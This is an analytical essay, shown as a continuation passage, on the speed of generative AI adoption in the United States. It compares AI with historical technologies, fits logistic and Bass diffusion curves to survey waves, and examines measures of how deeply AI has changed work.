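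ChatGPT spread much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent of Americans used it weekly just under two years after launch, and 30 percent about six months later. These figures are rough, because Epoch multiplied ChatGPT's worldwide users by the American share of visits to its website. ChatGPT was therefore about six years ahead of the trend at 10 percent and about eight years ahead at 30 percent, so it gained about three-quarters of its lead before reaching 10 percent.

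This early lead is unusual. In Epoch AI's data, the time technologies took to reach 10 percent adoption didn't fall over the twentieth century, and the fitted line slopes slightly upward. The century's acceleration happened at higher levels of adoption. Choosing a late starting date for generative AI would also make its first two years look extraordinary.

The trend overstates how much adoption has sped up, because Epoch AI kept only technologies that reached 70 percent and its data end in 2005. A technology launched in 1900 had a century to qualify, but one launched in 1990 qualified only if it took 15 years or less, so slow recent technologies are missing. The PC, for example, isn't in the fit. It took about 26 years to reach 70 percent of households, whereas a straight line through Epoch AI's two figures gives about 21 years for a technology launched in 1981. The internet isn't in the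 fit either, although its 15 years would have been below the line.

Epoch AI acknowledges the selection and judges that it doesn't substantially change its conclusions. That is right for the main finding, since correcting for the selection would lengthen the predicted 13 years and increase AI's lead. But 13 years isn't a safe forecast for the next household technology.

### When the clock starts

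The choice of starting date can change the result more than any of the survey problems. OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT's first model descended, in June 2020. Counting from then adds about two and a half years to every AI figure. On the St. Louis Fed's numbers, this shrinks AI's lead over the internet in reaching 40 percent adoption from three years to about six months.

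The start dates for the earlier technologies are also a choice. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. If they mark the start, PC use at work reached 25 percent in year seven instead of year three. Bick and colleagues chose 1981 because the IBM PC was the first computer to sell more than a million units. They also asked ChatGPT for the year of each technology's first mass-market product. Counting from the first big seller leaves out each technology's slow beginnings, and it leaves out more for some than for others.

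Electricity gives the widest range. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York opened on 4 September 1882 and served 59 customers within one square mile. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) counts only 513 customers by 1883. An article from the IAEE, an association of energy economists, describes early electricity as a product for the rich, at about $3 per kilowatt-hour in today's money, or 25 times the current average price for homes.

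Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, made electricity cheaper by selling to as many people as possible. He charged less to customers who used power outside the busy evening hours, because they would keep his plants running. According to PBS, he also wired homes cheaply and gave away appliances. By 1897 he had worked out a two-tier tariff that lowered many households' bills by 32 percent within a year. By 1909 the real price had dropped to about $0.38 per kilowatt-hour, roughly three times today's.

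Electricity therefore reached half of American homes 42 years after Pearl Street, 27 years after Insull's tariff, or 15 years after the price reached $0.38 in 1909. Counted from 1909, it spread faster than the household PC, which took 19 years. The next table compares the earliest and latest of these dates with the two possible dates for AI.

| Electricity starts in | AI starts with | Electricity's years to 50% | AI's years to 50% | How many times faster AI was |
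|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1882, first power station | ChatGPT | 42 | 2.3 | 18 |
| 1882, first power station | GPT-3 | 42 | 4.7 | 9 |
| 1909, lower price | ChatGPT | 15 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 1909, lower price | GPT-3 | 15 | 4.7 | 3 |

AI is ahead in every row, but its lead varies sixfold. The top row is the least fair, since it compares Pearl Street, a service for a few rich New Yorkers, with ChatGPT, a free product for anyone online. GPT-3 is a better match for Pearl Street, because OpenAI first offered it to a limited group of software developers, and ChatGPT is a better match for the cheaper supply of 1909. These two pairings give ratios of nine and seven.

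Another solution is to ignore launch dates and compare growth from the same level of adoption, as Griliches did for hybrid corn by starting each curve at 10 percent. This method can't be applied exactly to AI, because the Real-Time Population Survey first asked about generative AI in June 2024, when the rate was already far above 10 percent. But the survey does show that adoption rose 10 points between August 2024 and August 2025, from 44.6 percent.

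Television spread slightly faster, rising 11 points from 44.7 percent of American households in January 1953 to 55.7 percent a year later. Ownership of video recorders rose 9.4 points between 1987 and 1988, from 48.7 percent of homes with a television. Household internet use grew a little more slowly, rising 8.9 points from 41.5 percent between 2000 and 2001.

AI therefore spread exceptionally fast only in its first two years. In the following year it spread about as fast as the quickest home electronics of the last century. The later speed is more useful for estimating when a practice will pass a threshold it hasn't yet reached, because the launch is over.

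### Devices people already owned

Generative AI needed no new wires or machines in the home. In 2022, 96.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 already lived in a household with internet access. The World Economic Forum (2018) says modern technologies in general spread quickly because they need less infrastructure than water pipes, electricity grids or telephone lines. Tablet computers, for example, went from almost no adoption to 50 percent in about five years. Television had a similar advantage over the radio and the refrigerator, because by the 1950s most homes already had electricity.

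Comparing AI with other products that run on existing devices is a fairer test of its appeal. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Epoch AI says the game *Pokémon Go* and the social network Threads plausibly grew at least as fast, which suggests that ChatGPT's launch was at the top of the range for phone apps but not beyond it.

Because people can use AI on devices they already own, its faster spread exaggerates how much more people want it than they wanted electricity. The speed is still real, and regulators have to plan for it. Existing devices also make electricity's later spread a poor guide to AI's. In 1929 only 9 percent of American farms had electricity, so many non-users were waiting for a supply, whereas most Americans who don't use AI today could start immediately.

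### Products that failed

Lists of famous technologies contain only successes. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, asked online panels of American adults in 2022 and 2025 about 65 consumer products that reached the market between 2002 and 2018, including self-tying shoes and automatic pot stirrers as well as air fryers. By 2025, only six of the 65 were in more than half of respondents' households, and only two, wireless earbuds and smart TVs, were in more than 70 percent. Thirty-three were in fewer than 10 percent. The panels don't represent the whole country, but the pattern is too strong for that to matter much.

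Averages that leave out failures make earlier technologies seem to have spread faster than they typically did, so they understate AI's lead. They also make 70 percent adoption look like the normal outcome, when it is rare. Epoch AI's figure of 13 years to reach 70 percent applies only to technologies that get there.

Generative AI has already spread further than most products ever do, so comparing it with pot stirrers would be too pessimistic. But even a popular product can lose users, as smart speakers did when ownership fell from 39.3 to 33.9 percent between the two surveys, so generative AI's share could also fall below 60.8 percent.

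### Households and individuals

Most of the long historical series count households, while the AI figures count individuals. Counting households usually gives a higher rate. In 1984, 8.2 percent of American households had a computer, but 5 percent of adults used one at home. That year, 20 percent of adults used a computer somewhere, and 25 percent of workers used one for their job. A chart could show any of these four figures as the PC adoption rate at year three.

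Whether adoption is counted by household or by person hardly matters for electricity and television, because everyone in a home shares them, but it can matter a lot for the PC and the internet. Household counts make those two technologies appear to have spread faster than individual counts would, so comparing household figures with AI's individual adoption rate understates AI's lead. However, household ownership also leaves out computers at work, where most early users had theirs. The CPS questions on individual use are the better comparison wherever they exist.

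### Free access and purchase

Most people who use generative AI have paid nothing for it, whereas a family with a PC in 1984 had paid a large sum. Epoch AI calculates that about 5 percent of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription in April 2025, and the share had been falling as the number of users grew from 110 million to 500 million in 15 months.

Counting only buyers reverses the ranking. If 5 percent of American generative AI users were paying in August 2025, they would make up less than 3 percent of working-age adults, compared with the 8.2 percent of households that owned a computer at year three. Americans probably pay more often than the worldwide average, and some people use subscriptions their employers buy, so 3 percent is too low. But the true figure would have to be about three times as high to match the PC.

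Free access makes AI's lead over earlier technologies look larger than it is if adoption is meant to show commitment. People who paid for a machine had a reason to keep using it, while someone who tries a free chatbot can stop using it without losing any money. But free users have no bill to cut in a recession, whereas some telephone subscribers cancelled their service to save money in the 1930s.

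The best comparison depends on the practice a rule would cover. For habits people form on their own phones, such as asking a chatbot for health advice, it is free apps, which can spread within months and fade almost as fast. For practices an employer has to pay for and organize, such as screening job applicants with AI, it is the PC at work. Bick and colleagues found that 25 percent of workers used one three years after the IBM PC came out. Nineteen years later, still only about 70 percent of all adults used a computer.

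## Fitting a curve to the data and projecting it

Forecasters fit a curve to past adoption rates to estimate when adoption will reach a given level. This section uses the nine waves of the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), in which generative AI adoption among working-age Americans rose from 44.6 percent in August 2024 to 60.8 percent in August 2026. Forecasters mostly fit such data with the logistic curve or the Bass model. Both require a ceiling, the share of people who will eventually adopt, which can't be estimated from these nine waves.

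### The logistic curve

The logistic formula is:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate r is how fast the number of users would grow per year if there were no ceiling, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The yearly increase in adoption is r × A × (1 − A/K), which is the pattern the village's stoves followed.

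Fitting this curve takes only a calculator, because ln(A / (K − A)) rises in a straight line with slope r, and two dates are enough to find the slope. The expression is the logarithm of the ratio of current users to people who will use the technology but don't yet.

With a ceiling of 100 percent, the quantity is ln(44.6/55.4) = −0.217 in August 2024 and ln(60.8/39.2) = 0.439 in August 2026. It rose by 0.656 in two years, so r is about 0.33 a year. Use reaches 80 percent when the quantity equals ln(80/20) = 1.386, which is 0.947 above the latest value. At 0.33 a year, that would take 2.9 years, until mid-2029.

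With a ceiling of 75 percent, the two values are ln(44.6/30.4) = 0.383 and ln(60.8/14.2) = 1.454, so r is about 0.54. This curve never reaches 80 percent, but it reaches 67.5 percent, nine-tenths of its ceiling, around the end of 2027.

A fit through only the first and last waves is easy to check, but it ignores the other seven. A least-squares line through all nine, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a slope of 0.36 and reaches 80 percent around the start of 2029, about half a year earlier than the two-point fit.

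Running a curve backwards is a useful test that forecasters often skip. The logistic curve with a 100 percent ceiling implies that 32 percent of working-age Americans were already using generative AI on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the curve with a 75 percent ceiling implies 28 percent. The 100 percent curve passes 1 percent in 2011. A few people used image generators and coding assistants before ChatGPT, but far fewer than three in ten.

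Choosing a better growth rate, r, would not fix the failure, because no single logistic curve fits both the first two years and the next two. If 1 percent of people used generative AI at launch, a logistic curve with a 100 percent ceiling needs a growth rate of about 2.6 a year to reach 44.6 percent by August 2024. At that rate, use would have passed 99 percent by August 2026.

### The Bass model

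Marketing researchers usually prefer a model that Frank Bass published in 1969, which allows a fast start. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey its many versions. In its basic form, the yearly increase in adoption is:

(p + q × A/K) × (K − A)

K − A is the number of people who will adopt but haven't yet, and the first bracket is the rate at which each of them does so. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers people who adopt on their own account, for instance after reading a news story. The coefficient of imitation, q, covers those who adopt because others have, so its effect grows with the number of users. Starting from zero users at launch, the adoption rate after t years is:

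A(t) = K × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

When q is much larger than p, the curve is close to a logistic with growth rate q. When q is zero, growth is fastest at launch and slows from then on, so the curve is not S-shaped. If q is larger than p, the number of new adopters peaks ln(q/p) / (p + q) years after launch.

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 fits for earlier products, published in 15 articles, and found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. A later summary, the marketing text *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, puts the averages at 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. Most adoption of the typical product therefore came from imitation. With the 1990 averages, new adoption peaks 6.2 years after launch. Only 7 percent of eventual users have adopted after 1.7 years, ChatGPT's age in August 2024, and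 21 percent after 3.7 years, its age in August 2026.

Generative AI was far ahead of that at both dates. The Bass curve that passes through zero at launch, 44.6 percent in August 2024 and 60.8 percent in August 2026 has no imitation effect (q = 0). Its p is about 0.645, more than 20 times the average for earlier products, and its ceiling is near 67 percent. Adoption among Americans has already reached nine-tenths of that ceiling.

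| Date | Survey | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 75% | Bass without imitation, ceiling 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | No survey | 32% | 28% | 0% |
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| Spring 2026 | 61.8% | 58.8% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| August 2027 | | 68.3% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
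| August 2028 | | 74.9% | 69.4% | 65.3% |
| August 2030 | | 85.2% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

All three curves come within three points of every survey wave, but by 2030 the highest and lowest are almost 19 points apart. The choice of curve hardly affects a projection one year ahead, but it affects a projection four years ahead more than anything in the data does.

The Bass model also suits these data less well than its good fit suggests. *The Bass Model*, a technical note on using it for marketing, describes it as a tool for forecasting first purchases of a product with no close competitors. The RPS counts current users of generative AI, including those who tried it, stopped and came back, and can't separate them from other users.

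### The falling take-up rate

The two halves of the record differ most clearly in their take-up rate, the share of remaining non-users who become users in a year, net of those who stop. The rate is the logarithm of the ratio of non-users at the start to non-users at the end, divided by the number of years.

The share of working-age Americans who don't use generative AI fell from about 100 percent at launch to 55.4 percent in August 2024 and 39.2 percent in August 2026. The annual rate of decline was ln(100/55.4)/1.7, or 0.35, over the first 1.7 years and ln(55.4/39.2)/2, or 0.17, over the next two. These rates compound continuously, so about 30 of every 100 non-users start within a year at the first rate and about 16 at the second. If 3 percent of people had already been using generative AI at launch, the first rate would be only slightly lower, at 0.33.

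A Bass model with imitation predicts the opposite. As more people use the product, each remaining non-user sees more of it and becomes more likely to start. With Sultan and colleagues' average parameters, the take-up rate would have risen from 0.03 at launch to about 0.11 by August 2026.

Imitation could still fit the data if the ceiling on adoption is low, because people who will never use AI don't belong among the potential adopters. With a ceiling of 75 percent, take-up among the remaining potential adopters still falls, from 0.53 to 0.38. With a ceiling of 67 percent it is constant, and it rises only if the ceiling is lower. At 64 percent, for example, it rises from 0.70 to 0.90. The survey has already recorded 61.8 percent, so a model driven by imitation leaves room for only about five more points of growth.

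The simplest explanation for the fall in the take-up rate is that some people are keener to use AI than others. Those who had a use for a chatbot and were comfortable with software started soon after launch, at no cost and on devices they already owned. The people who remain are harder to persuade. The rate would therefore fall even if everyone eventually used AI, so the fall doesn't by itself show that a ceiling is near.

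The overall rate therefore doesn't follow the textbook S-curve. Use grew by an average of 26 points a year up to August 2024 and 8 points a year after that. Any slow start was over before the survey first covered generative AI. An S-curve may still describe particular practices that began later and spread by example, such as asking a chatbot for emotional support, which one adult in ten did in early 2026. A regulator could be badly wrong to assume that such a practice will level off because overall use has slowed.

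### What a point or two of noise does

The 2024 waves of the RPS had between 4,700 and 5,000 usable responses, according to the online appendix by Bick and colleagues. A simple random sample of that size gives a result within about 1.4 points of the true value 19 times out of 20, and weighting widens that margin a little. The drop from 61.8 to 60.8 percent between spring and August 2026 is therefore no evidence that use is falling.

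Work use shows the same problem. It fell from 33.3 to 31.0 percent between August and November 2024 while overall use rose. A year later the Federal Reserve (2026) reported the strongest quarterly growth in work use since the series began, but by August 2026 the rate was no higher. A forecast that extended that quarter's growth would have been wrong within nine months.

Errors of this size shift the projected dates considerably. If the true rate in August 2026 was two points higher, at 62.8 percent, the logistic curve with a 100 percent ceiling reaches 80 percent at the end of 2028. If it was two points lower, the curve reaches 80 percent in early 2030. Between the same two cases, the ceiling of the Bass curve without imitation falls from 71 to 63 percent. The yearly take-up rate is also unstable over short periods. It is 0.23 from spring 2025 to spring 2026 but 0.15 from August 2025 to August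 2026. The contrast between 0.35 and 0.17 is more reliable, because moving the last data point by two percentage points either way changes the 0.17 only to 0.15 or 0.20.

Changes in survey method can distort the curve more than chance does. The change in question order that raised the 2024 work rate also raised the overall rate for August 2024, from 39 percent in Bick and colleagues' first paper to 44.6. In August 2025 they had randomly given respondents one of two versions of the questions. When the survey began by asking whether people had heard of generative AI, 79.6 percent said they had. When it asked about use first, and offered "not heard of it" only as a reason for not using it, the figure was 88.4 percent. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people denied having heard of it to avoid further questions.

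Starting from the old 39 percent and ending at 60.8 percent gives a logistic growth rate of 0.44 instead of 0.33. This moves the projected date for reaching 80 percent about nine months earlier, to autumn 2028, without any change in people's behavior.

### Why early data can't show the ceiling

The ceiling affects a curve mostly near its top, so the data needed to estimate it arrive last. Statistical software will estimate a ceiling before those data arrive, and the estimate tends to be a little above the latest observation. Refitting the Bass curve without imitation after each RPS wave, always making it pass through zero at launch and 44.6 percent in August 2024, produces this pattern.

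| Latest wave | Rate in that wave | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 51% |
| Early 2025 | 48.0% | 53% |
| Spring 2025 | 51.9% | 61% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 64% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 64% |
| Early 2026 | 57.9% | 66% |
| Spring 2026 | 61.8% | 72% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 67% |

An analyst who fitted this curve in November 2024 would have predicted that generative AI use would soon level off at half the population. Use passed that level about six months later. The estimated ceiling has since risen by 16 percentage points to 67%, and nothing in the method suggests that it has stopped rising.

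This is an old problem with the Bass model. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined six innovations and tested whether a more flexible model would reduce the drift in the parameter estimates. The added parameters made it worse. The paper concludes that the bias is large enough to make long-term prediction with such models "problematic".

The ceiling therefore has to be estimated from evidence other than the curve. A survey can ask non-users why they don't use AI and whether anything would change their minds. Their answers aren't reliable predictions, but they do describe non-users. Without such a survey, a projection should give results for several ceilings. Use reaches 65 percent between early 2027 and spring 2028 on all three curves in the table of projections. It reaches 70 percent in late 2027 with a 100 percent ceiling, in late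 2028 with a 75 percent ceiling, and never on the Bass curve. Regulators can therefore put a rough date on a rule tied to 65 percent use, but the date for 80 percent depends almost entirely on the ceiling they assume.

### Ceilings that move

The formulas also assume a fixed ceiling, which is doubtful for a product that changes every few months. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, define the ceiling as the share of tasks on which AI leaves the user better off. A task counts if the value of a correct result, times the chance of getting one, exceeds the expected loss from a wrong result plus the time and trouble of using the tool. They test their framework mostly on artificial data, so it is useful as a definition rather than as evidence.

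Suppose a correct answer is worth $10, a wrong one costs $30 to fix, and using the tool takes $1 of someone's time. At 75 percent reliability, using the tool loses $1 per task on average, and at 80 percent it gains $1. A small improvement in the model can therefore make AI worth using for a whole group of tasks, and for people who had no use for it before. Use in Japan jumped when models got better at Japanese, which fits this account.

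**Falling prices** could work in the same way. AI companies charge businesses by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price of a million tokens fell 41 percent, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by its update on August spending. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found a further drop of 21 percent in a month.

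So far, cheaper tokens seem to have increased how much firms use AI more than how many firms pay for it. Among Ramp customers who track their tokens through its software, token volume in the week ending 23 October was 37.1 percent higher than four weeks earlier, and spending on tokens was 8.9 percent higher. The share of all Ramp's businesses that pay for AI rose by one percentage point in October. Price probably isn't what stops most of the firms that don't pay, since the median paying firm spends only $16.32 per employee per month, according to Kharazian. Individuals can already use the basic product for free, but lower costs can still matter to them because they let companies put better models in the free versions.

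Langrené and colleagues describe an extension of the Bass model that accounts for prices by multiplying the take-up rate by a term that depends on the percentage change in price. A price cut then makes people adopt sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling. If prices fall by the same percentage every year, the term is constant, and the curve is identical to an ordinary Bass curve with larger p and q. You therefore can't tell from a good fit to the adoption data whether falling prices have sped up adoption.

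*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) instead models each technology as growing along a logistic curve whose ceiling rises as related technologies develop. The model is theoretical and gives no figure for generative AI. A broader version adds supply, demand and investment, and can produce booms and busts when investment runs too high.

As a rough calculation, if the Bass curve without imitation has p at 0.645 and a ceiling that is 67 percent in August 2026 and rises by four points a year, then use also rises by about four points a year and stays about six points below the ceiling. It reaches 69 percent in August 2028, the same as the logistic curve with a fixed ceiling of 75 percent, so even a perfect measurement at that point wouldn't distinguish the two curves. By 2030 they would be four points apart, and the gap would keep growing.

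**People who stop** using AI also make the ceiling harder to interpret. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model that subtracts a fixed share of current users each year. Without imitation, and with a true ceiling of 100 percent, it produces exactly the same curve as the fit with a 67 percent ceiling if about 43 percent of non-users start each year and about 21 percent of users stop. The fit with the lower ceiling implies that a third of Americans will never want AI. In the version with stopping, use levels off at 67 percent because as many people stop as start, and that level would rise if AI became harder to give up. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases with repeated cross-sectional surveys, but they could by surveying the same people twice.

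**Agents**, AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves using software tools, could start a new curve on top of the old one. John Norton and Frank Bass built a model of this kind in 1987 for successive generations of a product. Write F₁ for the share of the chatbot's potential market that it has reached, m₁ for the size of that market, and F₂ and m₂ for the same quantities for agents. If each person counts once, the model gives:

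chatbot users = F₁m₁ × (1 − F₂)

agent users = F₂ × (m₂ + F₁m₁)

Agents take over some of the chatbot's users and add new ones. Adding the two lines cancels out the people who switch, so total use is the sum of two curves, F₁m₁ + F₂m₂. Alpay and Alpay write a similar curve as the sum of two logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, growth rate and starting position.

Because the curves are stacked, the total doesn't change when people switch from chatbots to agents, even if the switch completely changes their work. The new curve's early growth is also too small to detect in the total. If agents will eventually bring in 20 percentage points of new users and have reached 2 percent of them, they have added 0.4 points, well inside the survey's margin of error.

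Payment data give an earlier look, and they show little sign of autonomous AI so far. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that agents working around the clock would spread token use more evenly across the week and raise the weekend share over time. Neither has happened, and businesses use tokens in the same weekly pattern as they spend on company cards, steadily on workdays and much less at weekends.

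The test would miss agents that an employee starts in the morning and that finish by the afternoon, so it is stronger evidence against unattended work than against the use of agents. Kharazian also found that customer support teams' share of the AI spending Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, possibly because of customer service chatbots. That could be the start of a new curve in one department, but four months of data from one company's customers aren't enough to establish it.

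### Scoring an earlier forecast

Few published adoption forecasts are old enough to check. One is in Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), which used Ramp's data to put the share of American businesses paying for AI at close to 40 percent. A simple S-curve fitted to those data rises to about 80 percent by 2028.

Around the same time, Mousicos (2025), in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*, reported that adoption in Ramp's data appeared to be flattening after ten months of growth. That was wrong, as Ramp's rate rose from 43.8 percent in September 2025 to 55.9 percent a year later. Kharazian's latest figure is 56.8 percent, for October 2026.

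Whether Epoch AI's curve is on track depends on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year. A logistic curve with a 100 percent ceiling that starts at 40 percent in mid-2025 would be at about 63 percent in October 2026 if it reached 80 percent at the start of 2028, and about 56 percent if it reached 80 percent at the end. Ramp's 56.8 percent matches the slower path and is six points short of the faster one. If Ramp's growth over the past year continued along a logistic curve, its figure would reach 80 percent in about January 2029.

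That comparison makes the forecast look better than it was, because the two figures use different weights. Epoch AI weighted Ramp's rates by industry to match the mix of American businesses and reduce the influence of technology and finance firms among Ramp's customers. The 56.8 percent is the rate among Ramp's customers without that weighting. Ramp describes these customers as larger than most American firms and tending to be "high-growth, fast-moving, tech-forward".

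Ramp's overall rate depends on its mix of customers because adoption varies widely by industry. In September 2026, 79.9 percent of its information businesses and 73.7 percent of its finance businesses paid for AI, compared with 43.2 percent in construction and 33.0 percent in accommodation and food. Ramp doesn't publish a figure weighted by Epoch AI's method, but its rates by business size allow a rough substitute. Half of its small businesses paid for AI. If about 95 percent of American firms are small and pay for AI as often, the national rate would be nearer 51 percent, and the same growth rate would bring it to 80 percent in mid-2029.

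Two other problems affect the score. Ramp revised its method in June 2026, so figures it published before then, such as the 50.4 percent for March 2026 in Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), aren't exactly comparable with later ones. And "US businesses" in the forecast means businesses like Ramp's customers. The forecast has no chance of being right if it is judged by the Census Bureau's rate, which is about a quarter.

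On Ramp's data, Epoch AI's curve looks somewhat too fast, by between a month and a year and a half, but much better than the claim that growth had stopped. It has also held up better than the opposite exaggeration, in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled* (June 2026), that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". Some businesses use AI without paying, but on a logistic curve with a 100 percent ceiling, the share paying wouldn't reach 95 percent until 2032.

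Even 80 percent may be harder to reach than the curve implies. Adoption is highest in the information industry, where it was 80.0 percent in August 2026 and 79.9 percent in September. For the forecast to come true, the average American business would have to become as likely to pay for AI as a software company or publisher is now.

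## Measuring how much work has changed

A practice becomes hard to change once people have reorganized their work around it, which may be years after they first use the technology. Suppose 60 of an insurance company's 100 claims clerks use a chatbot to polish letters to customers. If a regulator bans this, they can go back to writing without it the next day. Suppose instead that there is no ban, and three years later the company has a system that reads each claim and proposes a decision. It has closed the team that used to read the claims, and 25 of the remaining 40 clerks use AI, about the same share as before. A ban would now mean hiring and training dozens of people.

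The adoption rate among the clerks has hardly moved, from 60 to 62.5 percent, but going back would now take perhaps a year's work, when at first it would have taken almost none. A rule-maker who follows only the number of users could rush at the start, when nothing is settled, and relax later, when the number is flat even though work is being reorganized. Measures of depth reduce both risks by tracking the hours people spend with AI, the tasks they use it for, and the effects their employers notice.

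### Hours used and hours saved

American workers spent 5.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026, and Harvard University estimates that this saved them 2.1 percent of their hours. Both figures are averages over all workers, including those who never use AI. If the 40.5 percent who use AI for their job work as many hours as everyone else, they spend about 13 percent of their working time using it, or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week.

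Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate how much time generative AI saves by asking everyone who used it for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The possible answers run from less than one hour to more than four, and non-users count as zero, according to the notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. In spring 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used AI for their job in the past week, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* By this estimate, they saved an average of about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

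Nobody can observe the week they would have had without AI, so these answers are guesses. They also don't show what people did with the time they saved. If workers used all of it for extra work, output per hour would be about 2 percent higher than without AI, or roughly half a percentage point for each year since ChatGPT's launch. If they finished earlier instead, their output would be the same as before.

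| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Spring 2025 | August 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours saved | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Savings rose by about half between late 2024 and early 2026 and have been flat since. The latest figure is slightly lower than the one before, but savings also dipped in August 2025, and FRED doesn't seasonally adjust the series. From one August to the next, savings rose by about a fifth.

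The share of hours spent using AI fell more sharply, from 6.3 percent in spring 2026 to 5.3 percent in August. About two-thirds of that drop came from fewer workers using AI at all. The August figure is still well above the 4.1 percent of 2024.

Some occupations are changing much faster than the average. In business and finance jobs, time savings more than doubled, from 1.5 percent in early 2025 to 3.2 percent a year later, according to FRED, while savings for all workers rose by a third. An agency writing rules for AI in lending or auditing should follow the series for those jobs, although it is noisier because it covers far fewer respondents.

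### Which tasks people use it for

Hours don't show which work has changed. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured that directly in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, using four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026. They couldn't read each worker a list of thousands of tasks, so they asked for the worker's detailed occupation and looked up its ten most important tasks in O\*NET, a US government database. They then asked which of the ten the worker regularly did, and which of those AI had helped with. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

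In an earlier version of the study, from July 2026, Bick and colleagues found that at least one worker in five used generative AI in 80 percent of occupations and for 40 percent of tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half did. They call this "widespread but shallow". Adoption was highest in management, business, finance and computing jobs, and for tasks such as analyzing data and writing. It was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or dealing directly with people. Some of that work concerns care or safety, where the risk of liability may discourage people from using it.

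Shallow use makes a practice easier to reverse. When only a third of the people doing a task use AI for it, the other two-thirds still know how to do it without AI and could show their colleagues. That safeguard disappears as the share using AI for the task approaches 100 percent, even if the overall adoption rate stays flat.

Forecasters often rely on "exposure" scores, which predict from the content of a job how much AI could affect it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that 51.8 percent of Korean workers use generative AI for work, and that adoption is higher in occupations with higher exposure scores. But in the American data, the scores explain only 5 to 53 percent of the variation in adoption between occupations, depending on the score, and 7 to 44 percent between tasks. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, possibly because of privacy rules and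 modest technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they work use it more. A regulator who chose sectors by exposure score might start with clerical work, where AI is spreading more slowly than expected.

Chatbot conversations are another source of data. Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with task shares from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot conversations, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The software that sorts the chats has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so a lawyer revising a contract looks like an editor. It put more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4 percent of workers. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat logs but 22 percent in the survey. Chat logs therefore make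 AI use look more concentrated in a few general activities than it is.

Minor uses of generative AI can still matter when they affect a sensitive step. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that 65 to 80 percent of public employees who use generative AI do so daily or weekly, mostly for internal office tasks. In social welfare and housing, few employees use it, but many of those users write meeting minutes with it. Writing minutes takes up little of anyone's week, but if officials later rely on them to decide whether a family gets housing, AI has changed the evidence behind that decision.

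### What employers notice

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment, and 89 percent reported none on sales per employee. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if that average includes the third or so who don't use it, those who do average only a little over two hours.

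These answers seem to conflict with workers' reports that AI saves about 2 percent of all hours, but both could be right. Sales per employee can easily move by more than 2 percent in a year for other reasons, such as a new contract or a price rise, so an executive might not notice a gain of that size. Workers may also use the saved time for things that don't raise sales.

Firms that have bought AI for their staff differ in how much they use it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) combines companies' ChatGPT records from six months after adoption with employees' job titles. Larger firms and those that invest more in assets such as software were more likely to adopt ChatGPT. Within a firm, many kinds of workers used it, mostly for writing, communication and pulling information together, but some groups used it far more than others. A firm-wide average can therefore hide a department that has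 already reorganized.

### Why electrification took so long

Shallow use could be an early stage of deep change, or it could be all that happens. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) describe economists' forecasts that range from mass displacement of workers within a few years to modest effects over a decade. They attribute part of the disagreement to how little evidence exists on how labor markets absorb a technology in its early stages.

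The most common historical comparison is the electric factory, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to place machines near the shaft rather than in the order of production, and they built upward to keep the shafts short. The whole system turned even when only one machine was working.

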